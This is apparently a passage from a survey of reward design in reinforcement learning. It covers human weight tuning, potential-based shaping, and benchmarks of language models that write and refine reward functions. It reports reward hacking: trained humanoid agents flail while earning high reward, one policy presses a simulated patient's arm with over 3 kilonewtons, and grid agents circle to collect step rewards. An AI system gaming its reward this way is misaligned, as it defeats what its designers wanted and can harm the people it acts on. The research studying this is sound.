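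| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Landings on the pad by trained agents | 20% | 63% |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

The participants with the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was significant ($p=0.042$), but the groups were tiny. In the group without the score, the average success rate was 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, this means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more person with a working reward would have doubled the group's average. The task's standard reward produced a successful landing every time, so even the participants with the score were well short of what these eight terms allow.

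People who had the score chose better weights, but it saved them only six adjustments out of 50. The researchers then had a program fit the weights to an expert's 148 judgements. Agents trained on the fitted rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, not significantly different from the 63% for agents trained with weights chosen by people who had the score. The program replaced the work of adjusting weights with that of comparing video clips, which requires knowledge of the task but not of reinforcement learning.

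*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) extends this approach to people who know nothing about reinforcement learning. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". An algorithm then removes redundant measurements, and the designer sets the weights by repeatedly choosing the better of two outcomes. Each choice rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. The paper presents the process and its theory but leaves trials with people for later.

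### The effort of a potential and of optimism

Someone who designs a potential function has to know roughly how good each state is. With optimism, the designer needs only one or two numbers instead, but still has to choose them.

| What the designer supplies | What it takes to choose well | Effect of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | An idea of progress, plus the step reward and the learner's starting values | Slow learning, or an agent that stands still |
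| Reward ceiling | The largest reward the task can give | Too low stops exploration early, too high prolongs it |
| Bonus weight | The size of the task reward, and a rule for which states count as the same | Too small has no effect, too large distracts from the task |
| Constant shift | Whether the agent can end an attempt early | Endless exploration, or deliberate failure |

In their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want, not how to achieve it. Booth and colleagues point out that one of Sutton and Barto's own algorithms nevertheless adds a bonus of $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ to the reward, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action and the designer has to choose $\kappa$. For an action untried for 10,000 steps, the bonus is 0.1 if $\kappa=0.001$ but 1 if $\kappa=0.01$, which is as large as the reward for success in many tasks.

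One number is easier to tune than many. OPIQ's best optimism setting differed a thousandfold between tasks, but seven trial values, each about three times the one before, cover that range in seven training runs. Trying seven values for each of the eight weights in Lunar Lander would take $7^8$ runs, or about 5.8 million. This favours optimism if computing time is cheap and the agent can safely fail. But if all seven runs end without a success, the designer learns nothing from the sparse reward about what to change.

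This comparison rests on counting the numbers a designer must choose and on researchers' accounts of their own tuning. No study seems to have measured how long people take to choose a reward ceiling, a bonus weight or a shift, or how often they choose badly. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty experiment also chose their algorithms' settings, but Booth and colleagues analysed the rewards. None of these studies asked people to write a potential, so the evidence on how much work shaping takes comes from less constrained kinds of reward. A direct test would give practitioners the same sparse-reward task, ask half of them to write a potential and half to design an exploration bonus, and record their hours, training runs and final agents' success rates.

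## Tests of rewards written by AI models

People usually design rewards by trial and error, and language models can now do this for them. In tests since 2023, models have done much of the work of writing and tuning rewards. This hasn't reliably prevented unexpected behaviour, because a model improves the reward according to the measure of success it is given, and that measure can also be wrong.

### Propose, train, evaluate, revise

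Most current methods follow the loop from *Eureka* (2023). A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent on each one and scores the agent with a separate measure, the fitness function $F$. It keeps the best reward and tells the model how that reward performed, and the model writes the next batch. Eureka needs several candidates and several rounds because a first attempt may fail to run or may train a poor agent.

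The search is for the reward

$$R^* \in \arg\max_R\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the agent that comes out of training on $R$. This is a different goal from policy invariance. A reward whose optimal policy is wrong can still win the search if training stops before the agent finds that policy.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes an example round in which the model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The model then revised the best reward using figures on how the values of its terms (reaching, pressing and centring) had changed during training.

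Some later methods replace the fitness function in this loop with a vision-language model that evaluates images of the trained agent, and others keep a population of rewards instead of only the best one. *MLREF* (2026) has the model that writes the rewards add, delete or rewrite individual terms instead of whole reward functions.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

It is hard to tell from the original papers which of these changes help, because each paper used its own tasks, models and training procedure. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that removes most of these differences. It describes each method as a list of settings for the same program. The researchers compared six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, including opening drawers, running, feeding a patient and walking as a humanoid. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards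 without seeing the ones that came with the tasks.

Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, with eight rewards in each of five rounds. REvolve, which keeps and recombines a population of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. The sixth method, CARD, trained four agents per search and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected from a tenfold cut in training.

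They then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model its last four exchanges
- summarising the feedback
- using task success as the fitness score
- judging a reward by the saved agent that earned the most of it, instead of by the agent at the end of training

Neither tips on reward design nor the simulator's source code gave a clear benefit. Even if nothing worked, about one of 30 separate 95% confidence intervals would lie wholly above zero, so one of the four that did may be due to chance.

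Extra rounds also brought diminishing returns. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. With 16 candidates per search, Eureka performed the same on seven of ten robot-arm tasks whether the model wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three tasks, which were harder.

One test measured the distance between the best reward from each round of the search and the benchmark's own reward. The measure ignores potential-based shaping, so two rewards that differ only by such shaping have a distance of 0. On the robot-arm tasks, the rewards from Eureka and two other methods were about 0.2 from the benchmark's, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision did not reduce this distance, and rewards closer to the benchmark's did not train better agents. The search was therefore finding rewards that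 suited the learner but differed from the benchmark's by more than potential-based shaping.

The researchers also built their own method from simple parts. They started with RDA, which ranks rewards by a vision-language model's judgement of the agent, and tried 24 variations on four tasks. The resulting method, ERA-U, beat every method with access to the true score except REvolve. ERA-S, a version that ranks rewards by the benchmark's own reward, came first overall. Both kept their ranks when the researchers left out the tasks used for development.

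These methods replace hours of a designer's work with computing time. On the humanoid tasks, one search took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. People still had to supply a simulator, a description of the task and, for most of the methods, a score.

### What the scores missed

Two of the researchers watched 257 recordings of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. In nine of the 67 recordings of humanoids meant to walk or crawl, the agent earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. The raters judged the movement in all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed wildly.

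To test whether reinforcement learning had found odd solutions to a sound reward, the researchers wrote two fixed programs that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place. These earned about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies. The reference reward for walking multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps. So the loophole was in a reward that people had written, and any search that selected agents by that reward could exploit it.

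In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate reward that the benchmark uses to represent patients' preferences.

This was a small study, and both raters were authors of the paper. They chose recordings to cover a range of scores, so we can't use nine out of 67 to estimate how often a search produces a high-scoring humanoid. Naturalness is partly a matter of taste, and the raters agreed on it less than on completion (correlations of 0.54 and 0.83). But they gave the humanoids the lowest possible naturalness rating 70 times out of 73, and few people would dispute that 3 kilonewtons is too much force on a patient's arm.

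### Debugging rewards in a grid world

In a grid world, it is much easier to tell whether an agent has done its task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong with AI-written rewards in nine MiniGrid tasks. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, write the rewards, and trained agents with PPO for 3,000 attempts.

One of the two common faults the study found was reward flooding, where small rewards for ordinary steps add up to more than the reward for success. In DoorKey-8×8, a version of the key-and-door task, one reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every forward action. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that goes forward on three steps out of four collects a discounted total of about 1.5, more than the maximum of 1 for reaching the goal.

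The other common fault was misreading the program's interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for "pick up" and "turn left" or by using information that the simulator doesn't provide. This problem largely disappeared when the prompt fully described the interface.

To repair faulty rewards, the researchers ran a short trial of 500 attempts and applied simple rules to the results. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program warned the model about reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, it warned that the hints might be too weak. The model could revise its reward in up to three rounds before full training. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

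| Task | No shaping | Model's first reward | After refinement | Hand-written reward | RND bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |

On DoorKey-8×8, the refined rewards nearly matched a hand-written and tuned reward, and on KeyCorridor they did far better. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best with no added reward.

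The comparison with random network distillation (RND) is less fair, because the researchers used one untuned bonus weight for every task. With a tenth of that weight, the RND agent solved a smaller version of DoorKey every time. But none of the three weights tested raised success on DoorKey-8×8 above 1%, so knowing about keys and doors helped much more than seeking novelty. The short training time also matters. If attempts last at most 640 steps, as in Forbes and colleagues' DoorKey experiments, 3,000 attempts come to less than 2 million steps, while Forbes and colleagues' agent without a bonus needed 2.95 million.

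#### What made refinement work

The quality of the model's first reward depended largely on luck. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same DoorKey-8×8 reward, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When they trained one agent on each of ten rewards written from the same prompt, the standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points. A designer would therefore have learned little from repeating the training, but could have gotten a very different result by asking for another reward.

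They also varied what the model was told before each revision.

| Information given to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about the current reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The differences between the last two rows are not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the list of common mistakes, which an expert can write once and reuse for every task.

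In a stricter test, the model had this list and a full description of the interface from the start. Each pair of runs began with the same reward, which the model could refine in one run but not in the other.

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, without and with refinement | KeyCorridor, without and with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2%, 94.6% | 52.1%, 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1%, 99.9% | 84.2%, 99.9% |
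| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5%, 99.6% | 62.7%, 77.9% |

None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, but this is only weak evidence that refinement does nothing, because the test had little chance of detecting an effect. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, refinement improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. With only four changed runs, the lowest p-value the test can give is $2/2^4=0.125$, which becomes 0.75 after correction for six comparisons. The results do show that refinement has less to fix when the prompt is better or the model is stronger.

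A simpler search with the same number of Haiku calls and training attempts did at least as well as refinement with warnings. Haiku wrote two rewards, picked the one that did better in a short trial, wrote two revisions guided only by scores, and kept the best reward for full training. Success was 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings, though neither difference was significant. Like the BIRD results, this suggests that trying several rewards and measuring success correctly matter more than an elaborate revision method.

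### Letting the model supply only the potential

The grid-world rewards were not potential-based, so they could have changed the optimal policy. A safer method is to have the model judge progress and then use a fixed formula to convert its judgements into shaping rewards.

#### Comparing pictures

Müller and Kudenko did this in 2026 with two small vision-language models. As the agent trains, their program picks random pairs of images from its experience and asks the model which one is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer". A separate network learns to give each image a score $r$ that agrees with these answers, according to the formula

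$$P(\text{image 1 is better}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

The program converts each score into a potential between 0 and 0.9. If two images score 0 and 2, the network estimates an 88% chance that the second is better. Their potentials are 0.45 and 0.79, so moving from the first to the second earns a shaping reward of about 0.34.

Policy invariance holds even though the potential keeps changing, because the agent learns from one potential at a time and every potential has the same optimal policies. Each time the scoring network changes, the program recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience, so both potentials in each reward come from the same version of the network. The agent's value estimates still have to adjust after each change, which Müller and Kudenko say may hinder convergence.

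The shaping could introduce an error at the end of an attempt, where the potential has to be zero. But even if the program left the potential at 0.9, the discounted error would be at most 0.006 after the 500 steps of the Meta-World tasks and 0.054 after the 280 steps of the kitchen tasks. That is small compared with the return of an agent that reaches the goal early and stays there, which is in the tens.

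They compared this method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the scores directly as a reward. For a fair comparison, they also added the sparse task reward to RL-VLM-F. The two methods did about equally well at opening a window and a microwave. In the other three tasks of the main comparison, the potential-based agents learned faster than with the sparse reward alone, while mistakes by the vision-language model could lead RL-VLM-F to settle on worse policies. In one task, pressing a button, the potential-based agents also learned faster than with a dense reward written by people. Each result is an average of five runs.

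The vision-language models were not very accurate, choosing the right image between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task. Always choosing the first image would have given 49.5% accuracy. In the Meta-World tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. Even so, on the two tasks where its answers were no better than chance, agents learned slightly faster than without shaping.

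Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of accuracy by replacing the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Agents learned sooner when more answers were right. When most answers were wrong, the shaped agents tended to do worse than unshaped agents at first, but they overtook the unshaped agents later, even when every answer was wrong. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on accurate answers. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may make exploration more efficient even when its guidance is wrong.

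Another possible reason is optimism. A constant potential of 0.45 with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.0045 on every step. For a tabular Q-learner, this would be equivalent to optimistic initialisation, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that the same holds for neural networks.

Shaping rewards need experiments like these even when they come with a guarantee of invariance. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes a similar use of a language model, but its pilot left out the shaping reward because of limited computing power, so it doesn't show whether the model's potential function would speed up or slow down learning.

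#### Placing the agent on a list of milestones

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that act as agents in text-based household and science tasks. For each task, a model takes the description and one successful expert attempt and generates a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. In a cup-washing task, for example, finding the cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. During training, a second model identifies which milestone the agent has reached from its actions so far, and that milestone's value is the potential.

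On average, the seven tested models correctly identified which of two partly finished attempts was further along in 92.5% of cases. They picked the right milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for random guessing.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not preserve the optimal policy. They calculate the shaping reward with a discount factor of 0.99 but discount the agent's total rewards by 0.9405, so the potentials of intermediate states don't cancel. This is equivalent to adding a bonus of 0.0495 times the new state's potential at every step, which rewards the agent for making progress early and keeping it.

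This can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose one agent completes the task on its 30th step without passing a milestone before then, and its return is 0.34. Another agent reaches a milestone worth 0.5 on its first step, then stands still, and its return is about 0.42. If the discount factors matched and the potential were zero at the end, the returns would be 0.17 and 0. The problem arises only when the milestones miss most of the progress on the better route, but a list of milestones based on a single expert attempt could easily leave out another valid route.

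The method still improved results in practice over GRPO, a baseline that gives every action in an attempt the same credit, depending on how the outcome compares with other attempts at the same task. Averaged over three runs, the milestone rewards raised the final success rate by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points for all three agent models in both environments. The largest gain was from 66.4% to 74.7%.

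The milestone method had two other advantages over the baseline, an expert's attempt for each task and separate credit for each action. Zhao and colleagues didn't systematically vary the mismatch between the discount factors, so it isn't clear whether giving up invariance helped.

### Judging the result

All these methods depend on a correct definition of success. When Wang and colleagues moved from grid worlds to simulated running and hopping, their warning system failed because those tasks have no point at which the agent succeeds. The agents earned high rewards with a recorded success rate of zero, so the program warned of reward hacking in every round and the model removed useful parts of its rewards. In the hopping task, refinement led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the ordinary reward for the same number of attempts. A different set of rules stopped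 the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results.

A vision-language model can rate agents when no score is available, but the BIRD researchers found that it was least reliable for the best agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring agents differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Such a model can be used to reject a robot that has fallen over, but it is much less useful for choosing between two that almost succeed. It also rated recordings in which the camera couldn't show whether the task was done, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the recordings themselves.

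People can't judge everything from a recording either. The raters' judgements of completion agreed well with the benchmark scores on the robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but much less on the patient-care tasks (0.36), where success can depend on how hard the robot presses. Double-checking only the ratings they felt unsure about wouldn't be enough, because those were no further from the benchmark scores than ratings given with medium confidence.

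AI models can therefore do much of the work of writing reward terms, adjusting weights and estimating progress. The expert still has to judge whether the learned behaviour is what was wanted, and sometimes has to measure things that are unclear from both the score and the video, such as the force on a patient's arm.
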